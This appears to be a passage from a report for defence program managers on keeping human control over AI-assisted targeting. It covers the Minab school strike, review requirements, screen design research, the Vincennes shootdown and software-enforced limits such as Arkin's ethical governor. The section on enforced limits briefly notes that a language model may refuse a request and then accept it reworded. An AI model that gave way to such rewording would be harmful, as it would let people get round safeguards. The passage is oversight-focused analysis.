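The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, so the best account of the cause comes from press reports of its preliminary findings. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026), officers at Central Command generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still identified the school building as part of the Iranian military base next to it. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

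A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It called the school "clearly identifiable" (Associated Press, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

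Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, written for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, adds that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That fits the preliminary American finding, since officers could have aimed at the school while believing it was military. The mission had no American account because US officials did not answer its requests for information.

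The US government has said much less. Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. He also called the investigation "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. Lawmakers say the general reviewing the case submitted a first report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to KEYT, a California broadcaster. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections. No published version had appeared by early December.

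Even the death toll is uncertain. A letter to the Pentagon from Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. According to the letter, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 if the reports are right.

Nobody has established that AI caused the Iran school strike. People suspected it early because both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. In March, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The developer's interpretation is informed, but it is weak evidence about this particular strike.

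US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. They also said that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Their account is the better evidence for now, but it is preliminary and comes from inside the organisation under investigation. Human error also wouldn't rule out a role for software, since an officer can fail to check a record that software has copied, ranked and passed along. The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven handled the school's entry or how long anyone looked at it.

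Much of the lesson for a program manager is the same either way. If the preliminary account is right, the decision that mattered was whether an old record still described the building. An extra twenty minutes at the final approval would have helped only if the reviewer could see the record's age and a recent image. Sorting by risk could have made matters worse, because a rule that gave quick reviews to buildings inside military bases would have given the school a quick review too.

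### Rewriting a weak requirement

"A human approves all strikes" sounds strict, but an unread click would satisfy it. The sentence doesn't identify the human, what that person must be able to see, or what happens if nobody answers. For fixed targets, a better version might read:

> The software holds each proposed strike until a qualified targeting officer approves it, and never treats silence as approval. Before approving, the officer can open the latest image and its date, the source and age of the record behind the target's label, nearby protected sites, and any evidence against the label. The officer can approve, reject, postpone or request another look without losing the rest of the list. The unit provides enough officers for each target to have 20 minutes of review at 1,000 targets a day, and the software releases no more than three targets an hour for each officer on duty. Only the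 commander can raise that rate, and the software records each change. In testing, typical officers work at the planned rate for a full shift. To pass, at least 95% of targets must have the full 20 minutes available, and officers must catch at least nine in ten planted records that mislabel a civilian building.

The numbers are placeholders, and each program would have to justify its own. The release rate matters most here because a supplier can promise that the software will slow down when only seven reviewers are on duty, but not that the Army will provide 42. The commander can still decide to go faster, but has to do so openly.

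The requirement also applies only to the time available for a decision, so officers need not use all of it. An officer who sees a clinic's red crescent in the first ten seconds should be able to reject the strike at once. If the software locked the buttons for 20 minutes, people would probably learn to do something else while they waited instead of reviewing the strike.

A threat warning for a pilot needs a separate requirement because a 20-minute review would last longer than the threat. For decisions that fast, people have to make most of the choices beforehand.

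### Setting intent in advance

Some researchers would extend that approach to much more of the battlefield. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano argue that final approval comes "far too late". By then, algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave a person little choice. Approving every intermediate step would restore that choice but lose the speed that makes AI attractive. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

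Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weightings that apply throughout an operation. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, and describe it with an analogy to sound. In a system's behaviour, A(f), low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down, as an equaliser does with bass and treble, to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(f).

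The picture is easy to grasp, but an engineer could not yet build it. Annett and Giordano give no worked example and no way to measure the "frequency" of a targeting decision. They define S(f) as actual behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in their diagram's caption. More seriously, they write in the caption that influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic, and fast-changing conditions are the ones a commander is least likely to have foreseen.

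Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, offers a more concrete version for autonomous weapons, modeled on the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before an operation, with expert advice and without time pressure. Devitt reasons that training can speed up gut reactions somewhat, but careful deliberation cannot go faster, so people need to do it earlier.

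She also suggests that commanders prepare with simulations. These would slow down very fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people could work through each decision. They would speed up slow ones, such as those on long undersea patrols, so that people could judge weeks of behaviour in one sitting. The simulations seem the most useful part of her proposal. A program office could pause one at each choice, ask the commander to decide, and compare the answers with the software's, since each disagreement would point to a condition missing from the directive.

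Devitt states that the chapter proposes a method and does not specify the legal requirements or operational limits for any particular weapon. The medical analogy is also limited, because patients who write a directive accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander authorises harm to other people, who have no say in it.

The main objection to both proposals is that commanders cannot foresee every case. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is dark or whether a road is open, can combine in 1,024 ways. A commander who spent five minutes on each combination would need about 85 hours, and real situations involve far more than ten facts. Orders work because general rules cover many combinations at once. But rules fail in unusual cases, and a subordinate who understands the commander's purpose can notice when a rule no longer serves that purpose.

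Minab shows how control set in advance could fail. If a commander had encoded "strike missile bases" and "never strike schools", software relying on the outdated record would have followed both rules and still proposed the school as a target. Annett and Giordano are right that the trouble can start long before the final approval. But in this case, a late check by someone with a recent image might have caught the error, which an earlier statement of intent would have missed.

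Programs can use both. *Losing the Loop* itself includes mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision support system, and an advance directive could contain the same limits and an expiry date.

The directive should also state when the software must return a decision to a person. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that sails itself until it meets a problem such as a collision risk, when a remote operator takes over. The directive also needs a default in case no operator answers. For a planned strike on a building, the default should be to hold fire. For a ship thirty seconds from being hit by a missile, the commander may reasonably set the default to fire.

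## Designing screens that present a recommendation

Even an officer with twenty minutes to review a target depends on what the screen shows. In 1988 an American warship shot down an airliner that its radar was tracking correctly. Investigators later reconstructed, almost second by second, what the crew could see. Although the ship carried no AI that recommended targets, its officers had to judge a label that reached them through a computer system, as an officer reading a ranked target list does now.

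### What the crew of the USS Vincennes could see

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were shooting at an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The ship's data tapes, analysed for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), show that the airliner climbed the whole way. It was at 12,950 feet and 385 knots when the first missile left the ship. The crew later reported that it had been descending, at 7,800 feet and 445 knots.

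Press accounts disagree about what the ship's Aegis combat system displayed. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reported that the correct information was clearly visible on the ship's computer screens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that neither speed nor altitude would have appeared on the large screens that the captain was probably watching. According to the inquiry, operators' consoles had a text readout that included altitude, while the four large screens shared by the captain and his senior officers could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time.

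Those large screens did show the crew's mistaken label. One operator's equipment had picked up a military identification code, and another crew member then tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the shared display. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment set to that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The large screens didn't show where the label came from, or the aircraft's altitude, which could have given the crew reason to doubt it.

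A rival explanation, repeated in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, is that the system reassigned the airliner's first track number, 4474, to a Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The captain then supposedly asked about the airliner and was told about the jet. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up caused by two aircraft sharing the airliner's later number. But its timeline records that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. That is close to the speed the crew wrongly reported, so the theory is possible but unproven.

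Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, given the unanswered radio warnings and the lack of time. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

Display design doesn't fully explain the misidentification, either. The crewman who called out a falling altitude had a console that should have shown it rising, and the captain's air-defence adviser never checked the readout in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested that people under stress who are sure of an attack may misperceive data that contradicts that belief. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two operators recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat.

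The investigators still recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted a simple "ascending" or "descending" indicator. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A program manager can apply the same fix to AI advice by showing the facts most likely to contradict a recommendation beside it, on the screen the decision-maker uses.

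### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to have the officer record a judgment before the recommendation appears.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. In some rounds participants had no AI, and in others they saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The remaining rounds used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. In these rounds, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button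 to see it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, from about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once to about 67%. These two figures are worked out from the averages. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so forcing is most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

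The benefit was smaller on a stricter measure that also required people to choose the best substitute ingredient. When the AI was wrong, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%. The rate at which people followed its wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, but that drop could have been due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that answering first works better than a pause. Online workers judging food photographs also have little in common with targeting officers, who have more training but are under more pressure to agree.

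The first question should be short and specific, such as "What is this building?" An officer who must write a full assessment forty times in a shift will start pasting in the same text each time. If officers' first answers become nearly identical whatever the image shows, the step has failed and the program should change it.

### Offering real alternatives

A screen that shows a single recommendation leaves the user only to accept or reject it. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the research organisation TNO suggests showing the advantages and disadvantages of several actions instead (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, a report on an expert panel in The Hague). He expects this to make users more critical and help them catch mistakes. He also thinks software can calculate safety or mission effectiveness but should leave the trade-off between them to people. A screen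 that follows his advice would show separate figures for safety and effectiveness, not one combined score.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing such a display. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while software offered a first-choice plan and a second. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better when the interface showed more of the software's reasoning, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Every version offered two plans, so the experiment did not test whether having a second option helps.

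The options also have to differ in more than how to carry out the same strike, because an officer who doubts the target gains no alternative from three routes to bombing it. For the warehouse strike described earlier, a useful set would be "strike now", "look again in an hour" and "do not strike", each shown with what choosing it would give up. More options take longer to read, and a planner can make a favourite look good by surrounding it with poor ones. A program office can check for such padding by showing officers the options without the ranking and asking whether they would seriously consider each one.

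### Reasons and the age of the data

Explanations have a mixed record. For *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a simulated three-vehicle convoy while software recommended detours. Six of the 18 recommendations were wrong, and messages from a commander contained the information needed to catch them. Participants also had to watch for hostile targets, so they could not give the detours their full attention.

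| What 20 people in each group saw | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of six | Average decision time when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 3.8 seconds |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 3.0 seconds |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 3.4 seconds |

Giving the reason for a recommendation cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds and did not significantly change decision time. The reason probably helped because people could compare it with what the commander had told them.

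The third row counts against the reasonable view that a screen should always show how old its data is. Wright and colleagues attribute the poorer result to ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report is four hours old still doesn't know whether it is true. In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. Showing reasons then made little difference, and adding the data's age again seemed to encourage people to go along with the software.

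Screens should still show a record's age, since officers reportedly relied on an outdated record in the Minab case, but they should also give the officer a way to act on it. For example, a screen could show "Record last checked in 2019" next to yesterday's image and a button for requesting another look. No experiment described here tested that combination, so a program should try it with its own users. The dates aren't helping if officers see old ones and approve just as quickly as before.

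The screen should also show when data is missing. On the Vincennes, a sailor checked the flight schedule for a matching airliner and found none. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. A modern system could account for delays and time zones automatically. It should also distinguish "no airliner matches" from "schedule unavailable", since a blank space could mean either.

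### When explanations raise misplaced trust

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of checking its content. Their results fit this. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could have compared the list with the photograph and found one missing. Few did, perhaps because a missing item is hard to notice. However, every suggestion in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results don't show how much of the harm the explanation caused.

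More recent work found that agreement with the AI also matters for trust. In the Pentagon-funded pilot study *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave simulated medical triage decisions to 263 civilians without medical training. Some saw the AI's explanation automatically, some had to press a button to see it, and some got none. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's choice matched the person's own. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Trust ratings were somewhat lower without explanations, but that difference could have been due to chance.

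The study measured trust but not whether it was deserved, since triage cases of this kind may have no single right answer. Still, it suggests that in targeting, an officer who already thinks the building is a warehouse may find the explanation most convincing just when a second look is most needed. The screen should therefore give the best evidence against the recommendation as much space as the evidence for it. Reading that evidence takes a few seconds, which would be wasted on a line such as "image quality may vary" repeated under every target.

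### Advice from language models

Fluent text makes these problems harder. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people used a language model for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. The researchers had planted plausible errors in its answers. People who relied on it too much often skipped reading the task, copied whole paragraphs and accepted false information even after hesitating. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and went through the material in more detail.

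A general warning label is unlikely to fix this. The same paper cites a 2026 randomised trial in medical education that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader choose which one to check.

Professional experience may not be enough protection either. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 758 management consultants, in which using AI on tasks beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgments by 19 percentage points. In the paper's own tests, which covered a narrow set of models and topics, language models tended to drop their caution about cause and effect when giving practical advice, though the right intervention could restore it. If military models behave similarly, a commander who asks what to do could get fewer caveats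 than one who asks what is known.

To reduce the risk that a summary's prose obscures caveats, a program manager can have the screen split the summary into separate claims, link each claim to its source passage, and reserve fixed spaces for conflicting reports and missing information. This format takes longer to read than a paragraph. The links help only if officers open them, so testers should plant a few claims that the linked passages contradict and check whether officers notice.

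### Stating confidence

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 recommendations marked "80%" are right. If only 60 are right, the score encourages officers to trust the system too much.

An accurate average can still mislead an officer about a particular building. Suppose testers check 1,000 of the software's building labels, 900 for buildings on isolated bases and 100 for buildings near homes. The software gets 98% of the first group right and 60% of the second, which makes 942 of the 1,000 overall. A screen could then truthfully display "94%" above a building near homes, when the officer needs the 60% figure. Calculating that figure requires enough test cases of each type, and it may no longer hold after a model update.

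Displaying the AI's confidence does not guarantee better decisions. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low did no better than the plain explanation. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of military-style interfaces in which trust rose as the display revealed more, but rose no further when the display also showed uncertainty. That could be a good result, since showing uncertainty should limit trust when the advice is weak.

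A single percentage also hides why the system is unsure. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a cockpit display for identifying other aircraft that separates belief, disbelief and ignorance for each sensor. In the logic they use, the three add up to 1. Two cases show why the separation helps:

- Belief that the aircraft is hostile is 0.45, disbelief is 0.45 and ignorance is 0.10. The sensors have plenty of data but disagree.
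- Belief is 0.05, disbelief is 0.05 and ignorance is 0.90. The sensors have almost no data.

An ordinary display might give "50%" both when sensors disagree and when there is little data. A pilot would want to find out which sensor was wrong in the first case and to get a better look in the second. Couch and Miller present a design without test results, and a pilot in combat may not have time to read its three numbers per sensor. The words "sensors disagree" or "little data" might be enough.

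### Checks before approval and easy rejection

People soon learn to click through a box reading "Are you sure?" without thinking. Medicine and aviation use stronger checks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that a doctor must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. For a strike, the officer might have to open the latest image and select the strongest sign that the building is civilian, which nobody can do sensibly without looking at the image.

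The same paper warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. People may also dislike the checks that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to choose between two screens. Officers' complaints still matter, because people who hate a check will look for a way around it.

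Rejecting should take no more effort than approving. If approval is one click and rejection requires a 45-second form, rejecting twenty recommendations takes fifteen minutes, which gives a busy officer a reason to approve them instead. Couch and Miller list missing controls among the threats to human autonomy, and a missing "postpone" button is an example. None of the experiments above varied the effort of rejecting, so the case for equal effort rests more on common sense than on data. The program can still collect reasons for rejections by offering a few one-click choices and asking for details after the shift.

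### Warning that a case is outside tested conditions

An AI system can be reliable in one place but not in another. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If developers trained it on images of Houston, it might not work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper adds that users can't always tell when performance has dropped. Gregor Pavlin of Thales, another member of the panel in The Hague, said that developers were working on mechanisms to flag when a system may be less reliable.

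For some of these alerts, the software can simply compare a case with a list of tested regions, seasons, sensors and target types, and display a message such as "not tested on snow-covered buildings" when something doesn't match. Detecting subtler changes, such as a new form of enemy camouflage, requires statistical methods, which cause false alarms.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations fall outside the tested conditions. An alert that catches 90% of them finds 18. If it also goes off wrongly for 10% of the other 980, it adds 98 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in six is real. Officers would probably learn to ignore it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so most alerts would be real. An alert that never goes off during a move to a new region is also suspect, because someone may have set its sensitivity too low.

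### The same recommendation on two screens

Suppose the software recommends striking the warehouse from the earlier example with one guided bomb. On the poorly designed screen, an officer can read everything and approve in 10 seconds. The revised screen shows the same recommendation with the changes below. The times are assumptions, like the 20-minute review.

| Element | Poor screen | Revised screen | Seconds added |
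|---|---|---|---|
| First view | A red box labelled "warehouse" | An unlabelled recent image and the question "What is this building?" | 20 |
| Options | "Strike" | "Strike now", "look again in an hour" and "do not strike", with the cost of each | 15 |
| Source and age | None | "Label from a 2019 record. Image from yesterday. Nobody has checked the building's use since 2019." | 10 |
| Confidence | "94%" | "Right 6 times in 10 for buildings near homes" | 5 |
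| Reasons | A paragraph supporting the strike | For: "Lorries at the loading door." Against: "People arrive on foot all day." | 10 |
| Check before approval | "Are you sure?" | The officer opens the map of protected sites and selects the strongest sign of civilian use | 30 |
| Warning | None | "Not tested in this city" | 5 |
| Buttons | A large "approve" button and a 45-second rejection form | Equal buttons for approve, reject, postpone and request another look | 0 |

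The revised screen increases the time to approve a strike from 10 seconds to 105. Across 1,000 targets a day, that adds about 26 hours of work, or slightly more than one extra reviewer on duty around the clock. But obvious mistakes are faster to reject. For example, an officer who recognises a clinic in the first image can reject the strike after about 20 seconds, compared with 55 on the poor screen.

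The building might really be a warehouse, with workers arriving on foot. The revised screen doesn't show whether it is, but it gives the officer several reasons to request another look, while the poor screen gives none.

### Does the extra time lose engagements?

Sometimes there isn't enough time to read the revised screen. A missile may hit a ship first, or a mobile launcher may drive away. Couch and Miller accept that a person can't take full part in a decision while AI speeds it up. They would have the pilot make the final identification but only supervise the sensors and the software that combines the sensor data.

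Not every improvement takes extra time, however. The reasons shown in the convoy experiment and the added transparency in Mercado and colleagues' experiment did not measurably slow people down. Officers can also run checks while something else is happening. If an aircraft needs six minutes to reach the target, the officer can spend 105 seconds of that time on checks and still cancel the strike.

For the remaining steps, the program should consider both the harm a mistake would do and the time before the chance is lost:

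| Decision | Time available | What the screen requires |
|---|---|---|
| A missile approaching the ship | Seconds | The recommended response, the object's speed and altitude trend, and a one-touch refusal |
| A launcher in empty desert that may drive away | One to three minutes | A 60-second version without the list of options or the check before approval |
| The same launcher beside a block of flats | One to three minutes | All 105 seconds, and no strike if time runs out |
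| A fixed building | Hours or longer | All the steps, plus the original records and time to question them |
| A plan for a whole operation | Hours or days | The staff's own outline before they see the software's, then several distinct options |

The two launcher rows would prevent some engagements. With 90 seconds available, the crew could strike the launcher in the desert but not the one beside the flats, even if that one was a genuine target. A commander may decide that a particular launcher is dangerous enough to justify the shorter version, and the system should record that choice.

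Units will also gradually misapply the categories if nobody checks how they use them. A unit with a long backlog has an incentive to call every target urgent, even a warehouse that will usually still be there in an hour. The software can prompt the unit for the reason time is short and show it to the commander. A moving launcher would justify the short version, but a backlog of 400 targets would not, because that is a staffing problem.

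## Designing limits that the software itself enforces

An officer can ignore a bad recommendation, however poorly the screen presents it. A badly written enforced limit stays in force until somebody with the authority to lift it does so, which in combat may be too late. Software enforces limits in four main ways:

- It can block an action. A targeting program may reject coordinates on a no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools and other protected places. A drone's autopilot may turn it back at a set boundary.
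- It can take over, as when a fighter jet pulls itself out of a dive.
- It can refuse a request, as when a language model declines to write something that its developer trained it not to write.
- It can report a person who does not comply, which leaves the person free to act but perhaps afraid to.

The program manager should find out who wrote each rule, who can change it, and who can set it aside and how fast. Reasonable answers differ by type:

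| Form | Who writes the rule | Who can change it | Who can set it aside, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Targeting staff and lawyers, with engineers who code it | The headquarters that owns the list or map | Two people at the unit, within minutes, or nobody there |
| Take over | Engineers and test pilots | The program office, after new tests | The pilot, instantly |
| Refuse | The model's developer, through training | The developer, in a new version that the government has tested | Often nobody at the screen, so staff need another way to do the work |
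| Report | Senior commanders and their lawyers | The same people | Nobody deletes the record, but the person can add an explanation at once |

A no-strike list built on outdated records, like the one reported in the Minab case, can fail to protect a school, so each list needs someone responsible for rechecking old entries. Adding a site should also be easier than removing one. A single analyst who sees children in a courtyard should be able to add the building immediately, while removing it could require two people.

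Language models need more caution because their refusals come from training rather than from a list of rules that people can read. A model may refuse a request and then accept the same request in different words, so any limit that must hold every time belongs in ordinary code outside the model. Refusals should also be obvious to the user, because an officer who receives a vague answer may not realise that the model has refused part of the request.

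Reporting is the easiest kind of limit to overlook, because the software doesn't block any action. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has suggested that robots could watch for war crimes by soldiers on their own side and report them, and that the robots' presence might deter some of these crimes. The same cameras could also be used to report a soldier for not firing.

### The ethical governor and the responsibility advisor

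Arkin also designed the best-known limit on armed robots, the "ethical governor", which withholds permission to fire unless coded rules allow it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* describes a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", which explains the rules to the operator before a mission and handles overrides.

The governor uses two kinds of rules. Prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking cultural property, come mainly from the law of war. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on a given mission. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. If it meets an enemy truck that isn't among its assigned targets, it holds fire even though the law would allow an attack.

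Before the mission, the advisor checks who the operator is and when they last trained. The operator then reads and accepts each obligation, along with any prohibition that has changed since that training, and types their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, the operator can override the governor in either direction. Arkin and colleagues define the result with a logical function called exclusive OR, in which switching the override on reverses whatever the governor has decided:

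| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | The robot cannot fire |
| Hold fire | On | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | The robot can fire |
| Fire | On | The robot cannot fire |

To permit fire that the governor has forbidden, two people must each send a coded authorisation, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The screen lists every prohibition they would violate, with the reasons, and the operator must check off each one. The system then notifies military lawyers and "International Authorities", which few defence ministries would probably accept. To stop the robot from firing, the operator can act alone and instantly.

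Taken literally, though, the exclusive OR logic has a dangerous flaw. Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack that the governor has permitted. Ten seconds later a bus drives into the area, and the governor's output changes to "hold fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that output too, and the robot can fire. The logic does not prevent this, although the two-person procedure might.

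A safer design has separate signals for "authorise" and "stop". The robot can fire only if the governor permits it or two people have authorised it, and nobody has pressed stop:

can fire = (governor permits OR two people authorise) AND NOT stop

With this formula, "stop" always means stop, whatever the governor decides later.

Arkin and colleagues spread responsibility across several people. The commander answers for authorising the mission, and the people who wrote the rules of engagement and translated them into code answer for that work. People who override a prohibition accept all responsibility for what the robot does, and it then counts as an extension of the soldier. This makes it clearer whom to investigate. But a typed name doesn't prove that the operator understood the rules, and no operator can guarantee that the robot's sensors will recognise a civilian.

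The design also mixes two reasons for an override. One is that the block is mistaken, for example because a hospital has moved. The other is to break the law of war itself, which Arkin and colleagues also consider, drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer's exception for an "imminent catastrophe". They add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits fire, so that the system can err only by not firing. A program manager can instead keep that override but limit it to mistaken blocks by making the two people state what is wrong with the block. They might choose "outdated record" or "wrong coordinates", but "necessary anyway" would not be an option.

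The published test was very limited. An experimenter posed as a new user and tried two missions based on real events. One was modelled on a 2006 case in which US forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, and the advisor correctly warned against firing near the cemetery. The test showed that the program displayed the right messages, but not whether operators who read them obey the law more often.

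### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a much longer record in real use. It entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

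Its designers ranked their requirements. The system must first do no harm; for example, it must not manoeuvre on faulty data. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who may be flying low on purpose. Preventing a collision comes last. Not impeding the pilot ranks higher because pilots would switch off a system that kept seizing control during ordinary low flying, and it could then prevent no collisions.

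The software therefore waits until the last second or two. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per second falls 750 feet in a second and a half, so there is no time to consult anyone. A pilot who disagrees can override the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. Because it waits so long, the software will fail to prevent some crashes that a more intrusive system would stop.

In 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft dived while his instructor shouted at him to recover, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. Some of them might have recovered on their own at the last moment, although a pilot who was unconscious could not have.

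Pilots have viewed the system broadly favourably. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 Air Force pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* and found that trust depended on the pilot's outlook, the situation and what the pilot had learned about the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that they generally accepted and trusted it. Both studies recorded what pilots said, which may differ from what they do in the air. The Air Force's research laboratory helped to develop the system and took part in the research.

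Auto GCAS is a good model for other enforced limits, but it is an unusually easy case. Everyone agrees that the aircraft shouldn't hit the ground, and the software needs only physics and a map to predict that it will. A program that takes control because it predicts that a building is a barracks would have neither advantage.

### Choosing how strong a limit should be

A program manager can choose among four strengths of limit. Advice warns the user without stopping the action. A soft block holds the action until a person gives a reason or makes a required decision. A two-person override requires a second person to agree. Nobody at the unit can override a hard block, though the rule's owner can still correct it.

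The following rule starts with legal clarity, then considers whether people can undo the action, how often the block is wrong and how much time they have:

1. If applying the rule takes legal judgment, leave the decision to a person. Use advice, or a soft block that holds the action until that person has decided.
2. If people can easily undo the action, use advice or a soft block.
3. If they can't undo it, the law is clear and tests show that the block is rarely wrong, use a hard block.
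4. If the block is wrong fairly often and there is time to consult someone, use a two-person override.
5. If there is no time to consult anyone, decide the default in advance, let one person override it instantly and review the case afterwards.

To put a number on "rarely", suppose a block stops 100 strikes near protected sites. Two reviewers then release 80% of those it stopped by mistake and one in 30 of those it stopped correctly. These rates are invented, and a program would have to measure its own with seeded errors.

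| | Good map | Old map |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes stopped by mistake | 10 | 50 |
| Strikes stopped correctly | 90 | 50 |
| Sound strikes that the override recovers | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong strikes that the override lets through | 3 | 1.7 |
| A hard block is better if a wrong strike is worse than losing a sound one by a factor of more than | 2.7 | 24 |

Many people would choose a hard block for a hospital even with the old map, but few would for a fence around an empty training area. Updating the map is better than either choice because it removes most of the mistaken blocks without letting more wrong strikes through.

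Applied to particular limits, the rule gives these results:

| Limit | Main consideration | Choice |
|---|---|---|
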